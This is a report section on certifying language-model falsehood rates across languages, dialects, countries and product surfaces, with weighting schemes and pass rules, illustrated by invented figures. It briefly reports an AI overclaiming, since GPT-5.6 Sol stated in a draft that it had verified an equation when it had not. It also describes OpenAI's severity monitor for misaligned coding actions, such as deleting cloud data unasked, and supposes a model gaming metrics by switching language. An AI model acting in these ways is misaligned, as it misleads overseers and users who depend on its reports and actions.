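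*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested models on 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. Shah gave the models good evidence for each claim, then corrupted it in various ways. Misleading edits to the English evidence reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 80.00% to 16.84%. Corrupted evidence reduced accuracy more in the languages with less text. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English first closed much, but not all, of the gap.

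A grader that is weak in a language can make the certified model look better there. Suppose 3% of a model's answers are false in both German and Greek. If the grader catches 90% of the false German answers and 60% of the false Greek ones, and raises no false alarms, it reports 2.7% for German and 1.8% for Greek. Greek passes a 2% threshold only because the grader misses more of its false answers. The certifier would have to ask native speakers to regrade a random sample in each language and then correct the reported rate, much as ul Islam and colleagues did. Ul Islam and colleagues considered human labelling in all 30 languages prohibitively expensive, so the cost of checkers will limit how many languages a certifier can cover.

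### Which language an answer belongs to

A language stratum could be defined by the language of the user, the question or the answer. These are usually the same, but a Polish student might ask in Polish for a covering letter in English.

Classifying by user is easiest because companies already publish usage figures this way, but it misclassifies many answers given to people who use several languages.

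If errors are counted under the language of the answer, a model could improve its Kiswahili rate by switching to English whenever it was unsure. A mistake in an English reply to a hard Kiswahili question would count against English. The model may also choose the wrong language unintentionally. In the network's test, models produced mixed-language output in every language except English and French. Still, the language of the answer seems a natural choice, because the answer contains the falsehood and the grader has to read it.

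The better rule is to classify each answer by the language the user wanted it in. That is normally the language of the question, unless the user asks for another, as the Polish student did. A reply in the wrong language then still counts in the stratum for the language the user expected. The certifier should classify each answer separately, because people switch languages mid-conversation.

Some messages mix languages. Many people in India write Hindi in Latin letters with some English words, and language identification software may label such a message as English or fail to label it. If the certifier drops the messages that its software can't label, it creates a coverage gap among people who write this way. A "mixed or unidentified" stratum with its own rate and share of answers would avoid that gap.

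Dialects raise a similar problem. The network's test treated Cantonese and Mandarin as separate languages, but models sometimes mixed Cantonese with a similar language. Spoken Moroccan Arabic differs greatly from the standard Arabic of newspapers and encyclopaedias, so a falsehood rate measured on formal questions may not hold for Moroccans who type the way they talk. The certifier could draw a pilot sample of dialect messages and split the stratum if their falsehood rate looks different. Otherwise, the certificate should name the variety tested, such as "standard Arabic".

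### Translated questions and native questions

When a certifier can't sample real conversations, the cheapest way to test another language is to translate an English test. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) notes that researchers routinely machine-translate MMLU, a large set of English exam questions, into dozens of languages. Scores on these translations show how well a model answers questions that English speakers wrote. Someone in Tallinn may ask about Estonian property law or a local school, and few such questions will appear in a translated test.

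*Gold vs. Translation* compared translated tests with tests first written in the target language, for 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It checked whether both kinds led to the same conclusions after accounting for strong models' tendency to do well on almost any test. Translated tests worked well for material that schools teach everywhere but were less reliable for local knowledge.

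Local knowledge is also hard to check from English sources. *MSQA* (2026) collected 1,064 factual questions natively, 913 of them in languages other than English. An audit found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 (4.7%). A certifier who translated answers to such questions into English would find nothing on the English-language web to check most of them against. Shah's result, that translation recovers much of a grader's accuracy, may therefore hold only for claims that have an English source.

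Models seem to store some knowledge by language. *MultiLoKo* (2025) contains 500 questions written from scratch for each of 31 languages. The 11 models tested on it nearly always did better when asked in the language the content came from. So a test that asks about Japanese life in English could make a model look worse than it is for Japanese users. A Japanese translation of an English test could make it look better than it is for them.

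Translation can also cause problems. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) used a translated set of factual questions, and native speakers who inspected it found problems like those other researchers had reported, such as poor wording and missing cultural context. The network's testers found that English names left in translated prompts mixed the languages and made the tests less effective.

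The effect on a certificate depends on the share of questions that are local. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which compared 79 models on questions in the original language and in English, had paid native speakers mark whether each question needed local knowledge, such as a country's history, laws, food or schools. A certifier could mark logged questions the same way. Suppose that 30% of Estonian questions are local and a model answers 8% of them falsely, against 1.5% of the rest. A translated test with only general questions would give a rate of 1.5%, and the model would pass, although its true rate for Estonian is 3.45%.

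Test questions written by native speakers only partly solve the problem, because the writers usually want them to be difficult and may choose subjects that users seldom ask about. Questions logged from real users represent the target population better. Where logs are unavailable, native speakers could write questions to match the mix of subjects in whatever usage data the developer has.

### One language, several countries

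German is an official language of Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and the right answer to a question asked in German can depend on the country. Austrians can vote in national elections at 16, while Germans and Swiss can vote at 18. Medical advice also differs between English-speaking countries. The NHS in England invites women for breast screening from about 50, while the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it from 40. Prices and taxes vary even more, and they change more often.

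A market stratum consists of the answers given to people in one country. The invented figures below are for a model that learned most of its German from text about Germany. In each country, 20% of the questions depend on local law, medicine or prices, and the model answers 1.2% of the other questions falsely.

| Country (invented example) | Share of German answers | Falsehood rate, local questions | Falsehood rate, all questions |
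|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 80% | 2.0% | 1.36% |
| Austria | 10% | 6.0% | 2.16% |
| Switzerland | 10% | 7.0% | 2.36% |
| All German answers | 100% | 2.9% | 1.54% |

The model passes comfortably in German overall, with a falsehood rate of 1.54%, but the rate is above 2% for both Austrian and Swiss users. Reporting rates by language alone would miss this because most German-language users are in Germany.

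The certifier also needs to know which country's facts apply. If the question names a country, the answer should be true of that country, wherever the user is. If it doesn't, the user's country is the sensible default. An Austrian who asks "At what age can I vote?" and reads "18" has received a false answer, though it would be true for a German. "In Germany, you can vote at 18" is true but doesn't help her much. The certifier should count "18" as false even if the model did not know where she was, because she will act on it, and could report separately how often the model lacked the user's location.

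For API traffic, the certifier could ask operators which countries they sell to.

In the EBU study, Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, and ChatGPT answered that the war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico. Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that the main target was the European Union. The example can't show that location caused the difference, because the assistants were different and each had instructions to favour the broadcaster's own reporting. But a Canadian grader and a Belgian one might each have passed the answer they saw. The certifier could catch such conflicts by having one person compare translated answers to the same question from several countries.

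Splitting every language by country would produce far too many strata, and most answers don't vary by country. The boiling point of water, for example, is the same in Vienna and Berlin. It makes sense to split only the questions whose answers depend on the country, and only for countries where the model has many users or for products that deal mainly in law, medicine or money. INCLUDE, a test described in EPFL's *Beyond translation* (2025), has ready-made questions for some of these fields, drawn from local academic, professional and licensing exams in 44 languages. GPT-4o, an older model, averaged about 77% on it.

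### How AILuminate grades by language

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, already grades models one language at a time, though for safety rather than falsehood. It tests how models respond to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and breaches of privacy, and a tuned set of evaluation models judges the responses. Each system tested in English or French gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received "Very Good" or "Good".

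A falsehood certifier could copy this arrangement. English and French grades are separate, so a buyer in Lyon can look up the French one. The grade for each hazard resembles a separate falsehood rate for each subject, which would help a buyer who needs the model only for medical or legal questions.

MLCommons has also moved away from translation. For a newer test that combines text and images, it is developing more than 7,000 prompts for Asia-Pacific languages. It writes them to suit each culture and has native speakers check them. By contrast, the international network translated 400 of AILuminate's prompts into other languages and concluded that literal translation was not enough.

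Adding languages to a test can be slow. When MLCommons added French in February 2025, it promised Chinese and Hindi later that year. Its more recent pages describe the Chinese text test as limited and Hindi as still in development. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so a language with two million could wait a very long time. A falsehood test could take even longer to extend, because someone has to look up each claim.

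### Rare languages

The certifier has to decide in advance which languages get their own rate. A reasonable rule would include any language with at least 1% of eligible answers or at least a million users. The second condition covers languages that have a small share of a very large product's use. Each included language needs a sample large enough to support its own result, whatever its share of use. If the certifier drew 10,000 answers in proportion to use, a language with 1% would get 100 of them, and even if all 100 were correct, the true falsehood rate could still be about 3%. The EBU's sets of 120 answers would also be too small.

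The languages below that line can share a pooled rate, which takes much less work to measure but hides the language with the highest falsehood rate. Suppose 20 small languages have equal traffic, and the falsehood rate is 1.5% in 19 of them and 10% in the last. The pooled rate is 1.925%, so the pool passes. These rates are invented, but even the nearly threefold gap between Sindhi and Hebrew would be enough to mislead someone relying on a pooled rate.

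Grouping languages with similar falsehood rates would reduce the problem, but no one knows which languages those are. In the study by ul Islam and colleagues, the amount of text in a language did not predict its rate. Language family may not predict it either, since Thoresen and Smart singled out Icelandic, a Nordic language like Danish. The certifier should therefore draw a small sample from every language in the pool and remove any language that does clearly worse than the others. Statistical methods that combine each language's own sample with the pool's can make these estimates steadier. The certificate should describe the result as an average over the named languages, with no guarantee for any one of them.

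Some languages will have too few logged answers or no qualified checkers, and the certifier should declare them uncertified. The same applies to a large language if the automated grader is unreliable in it and nobody is available to check its work. An untested language should not be pooled with others, because the pooled rate would then appear to cover it.

Declaring a language uncertified also removes its errors from the certified rate. Suppose the invented model's 1.9% covers 97% of its answers, and the remaining 3% are in uncertified languages where 8% of answers are false. The rate over all languages is 2.08%, above the threshold, but the model can still hold a certificate for the listed languages. The certificate has to name those languages and give the share of answers outside them. The certifier must also decide which languages to leave uncertified before it sees any results and without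 the developer's advice, or the developer will find reasons why its worst languages are too hard to test.

The chat app can identify the language of a question, so it could tell a user when the certificate doesn't cover her language. She might then ask again in a certified language, if she speaks one. That would help with a question about chemistry, but less with one about her local council, because sources on the council may exist only in her language.

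The certifier faces the same choice for small countries that share a large language. An operator selling a German-language legal assistant in Austria should not rely on a rate measured in Germany. The certifier could test Austrian questions separately, or pool them with Swiss ones and name both countries. If the certifier does neither, the assistant is uncertified in Austria, even though it answers in a certified language.

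## Weighting by traffic volume and by stakes

A certifier needs weights to combine the falsehood rates for each surface, language and country into one figure. The invented model's overall rate of 1.9% comes from weighting each surface by its share of answers. Consumer chat therefore counts 12 times as much as the medical and legal products, where a false answer could damage someone's health or lose them their home. If the certifier also weights answers by the harm an error would do, the same model can fail the 2% threshold.

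### Weighting by use

Volume weights treat every eligible answer equally, so the certifier does not have to judge whose questions matter most. The overall rate is the chance that an answer picked at random from the target population is false. Multiplying it by the number of answers gives the number of false ones, so a model that gives 10 million eligible answers a day with a falsehood rate of 1.9% gives 190,000 false answers a day.

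Software engineers have weighted tests by use for decades. In 1993 John Musa described the "operational profile", a list of everything a program does with the probability of each task. His *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, on StickyMinds, applies the method to a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Processing a fax call got 85 of the 500 test cases, or 17%, in line with its share of use. A fault in a task that customers perform all day causes more failures than the same fault in one they perform once a year. Tests that match real use therefore tend to find the frequent failures first, and the failure rate in testing is a fair guide to the rate after release.

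Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, shows the benefit of weighting by use with an example. A program performs task A 90% of the time and task B 10% of the time. Each task has ten faults, each fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the team has ten hours. If the team splits its time equally, five faults remain in each task, and the total weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

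By the same arithmetic, the team should spend all ten hours on A, which would leave no faults there and ten in B, for a weighted total of 1.0. Likewise, a developer that wanted to pass a volume-weighted falsehood test would do best to work on its busiest surfaces and ignore the small ones. But if a failure in B did 20 times as much harm as one in A, each fault in B would count for 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, against 0.9 for a fault in A, and the team should spend all ten hours on B.

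Musa took account of stakes as well as volume. He adjusted the test frequencies for critical operations, and he advised managers to consider releasing a product once its failure rate had fallen to half the target, provided that they had also resolved the outstanding high-severity failures.

Musa also argued that a rough operational profile is far better than none. That is reasonable advice for allocating test effort, but a certifier with a fixed threshold needs more precise traffic shares. In the invented example, moving five percentage points of traffic from chat to the API was enough to make the model fail.

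The certifier doesn't have to sample in proportion to use, because it can reweight the results. Suppose it checks 1,000 answers from each of the four surfaces and finds 10, 40, 15 and 30 false ones. The pooled rate is 95 in 4,000, or 2.4%, but that would be right only if the surfaces had equal traffic. To correct it, the certifier weights each answer by its surface's share of use divided by its share of the sample. A chat answer counts as 60% ÷ 25% = 2.4 answers and a medical or legal one as 5% ÷ 25% = 0.2. The corrected rate is 1.9%.

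Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use the same ratio to convert a benchmark score into a score for a particular deployment. The conversion assumes that the benchmark contains every kind of question the deployment receives, and that the model is equally accurate on questions of the same kind in both. The second assumption is doubtful if, for example, the benchmark's medical questions come from exams and the deployment's come from worried parents. The paper supports the deployment score with theory, but its experiments cover only accuracy on separate kinds of question.

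### A developer's own mix and a reference mix

Weights based on a developer's own traffic can mislead someone who is comparing two developers. Epidemiologists have the same problem with death rates. Suppose half the residents of a seaside town are over 65, and each year 40 in 1,000 of the older residents and 2 in 1,000 of the younger ones die. The town's death rate is 21 per 1,000. In a university town, only 10% of residents are over 65, and the rates for the two groups are 50 and 3 per 1,000. The university town's overall death rate is 7.7 per 1,000, although both age groups have higher death rates than in the seaside town.

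Direct standardisation removes the effect of age by applying each town's age-specific rates to the same standard population. If 20% of the standard population is over 65, the seaside town's rate is 9.6 per 1,000 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40) and the university town's is 12.4. Comparing these rates shows how likely people of the same age are to die in each town, though neither is the town's actual death rate.

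A certifier can do the same by applying one fixed usage mix, called a reference mix, to every model. In the table, model A is the invented model used so far, and model B belongs to a competitor with mostly consumer traffic.

| Surface (invented example) | A's share | A's falsehood rate | B's share | B's falsehood rate | Reference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 60% | 1.0% | 90% | 1.2% | 70% |
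| Developer API | 25% | 4.0% | 5% | 4.5% | 15% |
| Enterprise assistants | 10% | 1.5% | 4% | 1.8% | 10% |
| Medical and legal products | 5% | 3.0% | 1% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Overall, own mix | | 1.90% | | 1.41% | |
| Overall, reference mix | | 1.60% | | 1.87% | |

Model B has a higher falsehood rate than model A on every surface, but it seems clearly more accurate when each model is weighted by its own developer's traffic mix. When both are weighted by the reference mix, A is more accurate.

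A reference mix also makes a certificate harder to game. Suppose a model's falsehood rate is 2.3%, and its developer adds a feature that writes a one-line weather summary each time a user opens the app. If the summaries make up a fifth of all eligible answers and 0.1% of them are false, the overall rate falls to 1.86%. The model now passes on its own mix, although its answers to users' questions are no more accurate. The reference mix would not include the new feature, so the rate measured on it would not change.

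The choice of reference mix can decide which model has the lower overall falsehood rate. Model C has the same rates as A for enterprise assistants and for medical and legal products, but its rate is 0.6% in chat and 6.0% through the API. C's overall rate is lower than A's whenever chat's share is more than five times the API's, because C's rate is 0.4 points lower in chat and 2.0 points higher through the API. With the reference mix in the table, A's overall rate is 1.60% and C's is 1.62%. If 80% of the reference mix were chat and 5% were API traffic, A's rate would be 1.30% and C's would be 1.08%.

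The choice of weights also affects the level of the rates. When the United States moved its standard for death rates from the population of 1940 to that of 2000, the published age-adjusted rates rose steeply. The number of deaths had not changed, but the 2000 population was older and so gave more weight to deaths in old age. If a falsehood certificate has a fixed 2% threshold, a similar change in weights could make several models fail at once.

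Standardisation corrects for differences between strata but not within them. Coding makes up about a third of Claude.ai conversations but only a small share of ChatGPT messages, so "consumer chat" covers a different mix of questions at each company. The certifier would need to divide chat by subject before applying the reference mix. A developer may also have no product in one of the strata, and so no rate to put in the formula.

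A certificate for a single product should use the developer's own mix, since its readers want to know about that product's answers. The reference rate is worth publishing beside it for people choosing between models, with a clear statement that it describes a standard customer base rather than the developer's.

### Deriving a stakes-weighted rate

Under either mix, a false film date counts as much as a false drug dose unless the strata are also weighted by stakes. Suppose a stratum's stakes weight equals the average harm done by a false answer in it. If a model gives N answers, the stratum contains N × share × rate false ones, where share is its fraction of all answers and rate is its falsehood rate. Its total harm is therefore N × share × rate × stakes weight, and adding up the strata gives the harm from all the model's falsehoods.

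That total has no natural scale, so a 2% threshold can't apply to it. The certifier therefore divides it by the harm that would result if every answer were false, which is the sum of N × share × stakes weight. N cancels out:

stakes-weighted rate = sum of (share × stakes weight × falsehood rate) ÷ sum of (share × stakes weight)

Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them would double both sums. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary volume-weighted rate.

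Suppose that the certifier gives consumer chat and the API a weight of 1, enterprise assistants 2, and medical and legal products 20.

| Surface (invented example) | Share | Stakes weight | Share × weight | Share × weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 60% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60% |
| Developer API | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00% |
| Enterprise assistants | 10% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.30% |
| Medical and legal products | 5% | 20 | 1.00 | 3.00% |
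| Total | | | 2.05 | 4.90% |

The stakes-weighted rate is 4.90% ÷ 2.05, or 2.4%, and the model fails. The medical and legal products make up 5% of the answers but 49% of the total weight. The share of the weight from the API, which has the highest falsehood rate, falls from 25% to 12%.

The 2.4% is now the share of the possible harm that occurs, so a headline such as "2.4% of answers are false" would be wrong. This share is harder to explain to the public than the chance that an answer is false.

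The stakes-weighted rate is also harder to measure. If the certifier draws 2,000 independent answers in proportion to use, only 100 of them come from the medical and legal products, and about three of those will be false. One more or one fewer false answer among those 100 changes the stakes-weighted rate by half a percentage point. Its margin of error is about 1.7 points either way, compared with 0.6 points for the volume-weighted rate from the same sample. A certifier using stakes weights would have to check many more medical and legal answers than a sample proportional to traffic would include.

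### What a stakes weight measures

The weight of 20 is an assumption. To justify a weight, the certifier could break harm into the number of people an answer reaches, the chance that they act on it without checking, and the damage if they do. Suppose a false answer in a hospital product could do 100 units of damage, but a doctor would act on it only 20% of the time, which gives a weight of 20. A false answer to a parent who asks a chat app about a child's medicine might do only 50 units of damage, but the parent might act on it 80% of the time. The consumer answer would then have a weight of 40, twice that of the clinical one.

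For that reason, certifiers should assign stakes weights to questions rather than to surfaces. Suppose a tenth of the invented model's chat answers concern health, law or money. If 2.5% of these answers are false, compared with 0.83% of the other chat answers, the overall chat rate is still 1.0%. The certifier gives the health, law and money answers a weight of 20, the same as the medical and legal products, and the other chat answers a weight of 1. The average weight of a chat answer is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9.

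If the certifier applies the weight of 2.9 to chat as a whole, the stakes-weighted rate is 1.9% and the model passes. Weighting the two groups of chat answers separately raises the rate to 2.4%, and the model fails. The rate rises because the extra weight then falls on the answers that are riskier and more often false, instead of being spread over all the chat answers, most of which are harmless and accurate. An average weight for a surface gives the right result only if the model is equally accurate on that surface's high-stakes and low-stakes questions.

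Subject alone may still be too broad a category for weighting. OpenAI tests health answers on HealthBench, which scores them against a rubric, and on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 8.7 points on the professional version but by less than one point on the general one. These scores measure quality rather than falsehood rates, but they show that a model can improve substantially on clinicians' questions and barely on general health questions, which a single "medical" weight would group together.

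### How far the result moves

The weights affect the result only when the strata have different falsehood rates. The stakes-weighted rate is an average, so it lies between the lowest and highest stratum rates, which are 1.0% and 4.0% in the invented example. If every stratum were below 2%, no set of weights could make the model fail.

When some strata pass and others fail, the weights can decide the result:

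| Chat | API | Enterprise | Medical and legal | Stakes-weighted rate | Under 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.90% | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.04% | No |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 2.39% | No |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 2.79% | No |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 2.92% | No |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 1.88% | Yes |

Raising the medical and legal weight from 20 to 100 adds only 0.4 points, because those products already dominate the average. The last row, which gives chat a weight of 3, is more troubling. A developer could correctly argue that chat deserves this weight because many people ask chat apps about their health. The model then passes, even though the change sounds like a stricter test, because chat has the lowest falsehood rate.

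The certifier can avoid some disputes by publishing the weight at which the result changes. With weights of 1, 1 and 2 for the other surfaces, the model fails whenever the medical and legal weight is above 4. People who disagree about whether that weight should be 10 or 50 can still agree that the model fails. If the result changed at 15 instead, the certifier would have to admit that it depends on a judgement about harm.

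Developers already make numerical choices that reorder their own models. Long answers tend to score higher on OpenAI's HealthBench, so the company deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. This adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from the highest score of the eight models OpenAI compares (64.2) to the lowest (50.9), and GPT-5.6 Sol from seventh place to a tie for second.

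The adjustment has a sound purpose, since padding can raise a score without helping anyone. OpenAI publishes the penalty and both sets of scores, so readers can see its effect. A certifier that weights by stakes should at least publish the weights and both the weighted and unweighted rates.

### Who should set the weights

Developers know how people use their models, but they also know which weights would let them pass. An independent certifier has less reason to favour particular weights, though certifiers with lenient weights will attract more customers if developers pay for the test and can choose who runs it. A regulator could set the same weights for everybody. The EU's AI Act separates high-risk uses such as hiring from other uses, and a certifier could use those categories to decide which questions count as high-stakes. But the categories don't show whether a false answer about a job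 application does five times or fifty times as much harm as one about a recipe.

Evidence about harm could narrow the range of weights. Insurers' records of claims against doctors and lawyers would give some idea of what bad advice costs, though they miss people who never found out the advice was bad. Professionals could rank sample errors by severity, as could the people those errors would affect. A patient may give more weight than a doctor to an error that causes six months of pain but no lasting injury, so the certifier could publish results for both sets of weights.

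### Grading the errors themselves

A stakes weight depends on the question, but two false answers to the same question can differ greatly in severity. A reply about a blood-pressure drug might give the wrong year of approval or the wrong dose. Suppose one medical product gives 30 false answers in 1,000, one of which could seriously injure a patient, and another gives 20 false answers in 1,000, eight of which could. The second product has a lower falsehood rate but gives eight times as many answers that could cause serious injury.

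OpenAI looks for misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 in coding work with an automated monitor that assigns each case a severity level from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 applies only when the monitor classifies the behaviour as part of a broader misaligned plan, and only artificial tests of the monitor have ever triggered that level.

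This scale would need changes before a certifier could use it for falsehoods. Its top level requires a plan behind the behaviour, but a wrong dose is just as dangerous if the model gave it by mistake. OpenAI also lists overclaiming success as an example of low-severity behaviour. In one of its own cases, GPT-5.6 Sol updated an internal research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. If nobody had challenged the claim, other researchers might have built on it.

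A severity scale also needs to stay the same over time. OpenAI warns that its levels are similar to those in its earlier system cards but not directly comparable.

Averaging the levels would be a mistake, because a scale from 0 to 4 only ranks errors. An average would treat four level-1 errors as equal to one level-4 error, and nobody has shown that they are. Counting the errors at or above a chosen level is safer. OpenAI did this when it reported that GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol on a matched set of coding tasks. The choice of level then matters a lot, as it did for the "severe" hallucinations in Pieces' advertising.

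### OpenAI's flagged conversations

OpenAI has published error rates for different populations, which amounts to weighting usage differently. It measured GPT-5 on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, but it measured GPT-5.6 on conversations that people had flagged as containing factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI states that these conversations are meant to be especially prone to hallucination and are not "a representative slice of all production traffic". It used flagged conversations again for Astra, and warned that their error rates should be much higher than in production and that readers should not treat them as production rates.

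The GPT-5.6 card also contains figures that approximate ordinary use. From a uniform sample of consenting users' text conversations, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's conversation turns would break its harassment policy. This rate is not comparable with the model's error rate on flagged conversations, because the two cover different groups of conversations. OpenAI could presumably check the uniform sample for falsehoods too, although that would take far more work than checking for harassment.

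For each flagged conversation, OpenAI records whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. These tests help show whether a developer has fixed known problems, and they require far less checking per error found than a random sample.

Comparing models on flagged conversations can make the newer one look better than it is. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 1,000 questions falsely, but only 20 of those questions are the same. Users flag all 50 of the older model's errors, and the developer tests both models on those questions. If the older model repeats its mistakes, it gets all 50 wrong, while the newer one gets 20 wrong. The newer model seems to make 60% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate. OpenAI's flagged conversations come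 from users of its "prior models", so this effect could account for some of the improvement it reports. The effect would be smaller if the older models answered differently on a second attempt.

Users can also flag only the errors they notice. Someone who knows a football club's history will notice a wrong score, but a patient who asks about a drug interaction probably doesn't know the answer. The errors that mislead people most completely are therefore the least likely to be in the flagged set, which gives no weight to unflagged conversations, even those where a user was harmed by believing a false answer.

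### OpenAI's high-stakes prompts

OpenAI has reported results for its Instant models, the fast models that most ChatGPT users get by default, on a separate set of prompts in fields such as medicine, law and finance. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on these prompts than GPT-5.3 Instant. Two months earlier, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) compared that model with its predecessors on the same two kinds of test.

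| Comparison | Reduction on high-stakes prompts | Reduction on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant against earlier models, with web search | 26.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant against earlier models, without web search | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant against GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% | 37.3% |

The reductions were larger on the high-stakes prompts every time. OpenAI may have concentrated on those fields, or the flagged conversations may be harder to improve on. GPT-5.3 Instant reduced hallucinations by a tenth or by more than a quarter, depending on the test set and whether the model could search. Neither set measures the reduction across ordinary traffic.

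A relative reduction doesn't show whether a model would pass a 2% threshold. If GPT-5.5 Instant's falsehood rate on high-stakes claims is 52.5% lower than GPT-5.3 Instant's, it is below 2% only if GPT-5.3 Instant's was below 4.2%. When an event is rare, a small absolute change in its rate can be a large relative change. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content 40% more often than GPT-5.5, an increase from 0.05% to 0.07%.

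"Fewer hallucinated claims" is also ambiguous, because it could mean fewer false claims in total or a lower falsehood rate per claim. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's replies as tighter than its predecessor's. If they contained 30% fewer claims, a 52.5% drop in total false claims would be only a 32% drop in the rate per claim. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which it meant, or explain how it had chosen the high-stakes prompts. If experts wrote them to be difficult, the model could be more accurate on the medical questions people usually ask. It could also be less accurate, if real users leave out details that an expert would include.

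### Whether small groups have an equal claim

Weighting by volume is fair in the sense that an answer to an Icelandic speaker counts as much as an answer to a Spanish speaker. A certifier would need a reason to give the Icelandic answer more weight, and higher stakes could be one. Someone who speaks a language with few speakers may have fewer other sources to check an answer against, and so may be more likely to rely on it.

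This reason justifies a somewhat higher weight, but not one large enough for a small language to noticeably affect the overall rate. For a language with 0.1% of answers to count as much as one with 10%, each of its answers would need 100 times the weight. A false answer about a bus timetable doesn't do 100 times as much harm in Icelandic as in Spanish. The same applies to a surface with few users, unless its subject is unusually dangerous.

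Alternatively, the certifier could give every language the same total weight, whatever its traffic. A language with 100,000 users would then affect the falsehood rate as much as one with 100 million, and the rate would depend heavily on the languages with the smallest and noisiest samples. It would also depend on how the certifier divided languages, since counting Norwegian's two written standards separately would double Norwegian's weight.

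If 10% of a model's answers in one language are false, an overall falsehood rate under 2% would be wrong for speakers of that language, however the average is weighted. They would still need their own rate.

### One blended figure or two

A single stakes-weighted rate gives developers a reason to fix dangerous errors first and lets a regulator rank many models by the harm their falsehoods are likely to do. It also gives an overall ranking when each of two models does better on a different measure, but that ranking depends on somebody's view of harm.

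But a blend lets a good result on one surface make up for a bad one on another. With weights of 1, 1, 2 and 20, the invented developer could get under the threshold by cutting the API's falsehood rate from 4.0% to just below 0.8%. The medical and legal products could stay at 3.0%, and patients would be no safer than before. Raising the weight on those products to 24 would prevent this, because the model would then fail even if the API made no errors. The developer could still pass by also improving chat and the enterprise assistants, unless the weight were 42 or more.

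The certifier can avoid this by reporting two figures, the volume-weighted rate over all eligible answers and the rate for high-stakes answers alone. If the medical and legal products are the high-stakes group, the invented model's figures are 1.9% and 3.0%. Each figure is still the share of a named set of answers that are false, and neither requires a number for how much worse a medical error is. Musa's rule for releasing software similarly sets one condition on the failure rate and another on severe failures. OpenAI also reports its high-stakes and flagged results separately.

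Readers can still calculate a blended rate with their own weight if the certificate gives the high-stakes share of answers (5% here) and the falsehood rate for the other answers (1.84%). A hospital might choose a weight of 50 and get 2.7%, while a games company would probably ignore the high-stakes rate.

The two-figure approach still requires a decision about which questions are high-stakes, and a developer would benefit from a narrow definition that left out its worst answers. Keywords alone would miss some high-stakes questions, such as "Can I take these together?" asked with a photograph of two pill bottles. The certifier should therefore check a random sample of the questions that its software has labelled as ordinary. Suppose the software labels 11% of questions as high-stakes, and the certifier finds 10 more in a sample of 500 from the rest. Those 10 represent about 1.8% of all questions,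 so the software has missed roughly one high-stakes question in seven.

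## Pass rules and sample sizes when there are many strata

A certifier that has a falsehood rate for each surface and language still needs a pass rule to decide from those rates whether the model gets a certificate. The certifier could require the average rate to be below 2%, or require every stratum's rate to be below 2%. It could also require an average below 2% and set a looser cap, such as 5%, on each stratum. Or it could give no single verdict and publish a list of the strata that passed. The table applies the four rules to the invented model, whose true rates are 1.0% in consumer chat, 4.0% through the API, 1.5% in enterprise assistants and 3.0% in the medical and legal products.

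| Pass rule | Result for the invented model | What an API customer can conclude from a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Average below 2% | Certified | Nothing about the API in particular |
| Every stratum below 2% | Refused | The API's rate is below 2% |
| Average below 2%, every stratum below 5% | Certified | The API's rate is below 5% |
| List of strata that passed | Chat and enterprise assistants listed | Whether the API passed |

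Requiring every stratum to pass protects each customer, but the developer then loses the whole certificate if one stratum fails. A developer with 49 accurate languages and one inaccurate one could pass by withdrawing the product from that language's speakers, or by persuading the certifier to merge it with a larger language. The certifier would have to finalize the strata before testing.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a rule similar to the average with a cap. A system may process financial documents automatically only if its overall score reaches a set level and, for each type of critical error, such as a wrong amount or currency, an upper confidence bound on the error rate is within a separate limit. The owner of the workflow chooses each limit. A falsehood certifier could likewise set a cap of 2% for medical and legal products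 and 5% elsewhere, and the invented model would then fail. The certificate should state the caps as well as the average.

### How many answers show a rate below 2%

A measured rate just under the limit is weak evidence, because the sample may have been lucky. For example, *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) set each language's threshold at the lowest confidence above which no more than 5% of a model's decisions were wrong. On data not used to set the thresholds, the error rate exceeded 5% in about half of the combinations of language and data split.

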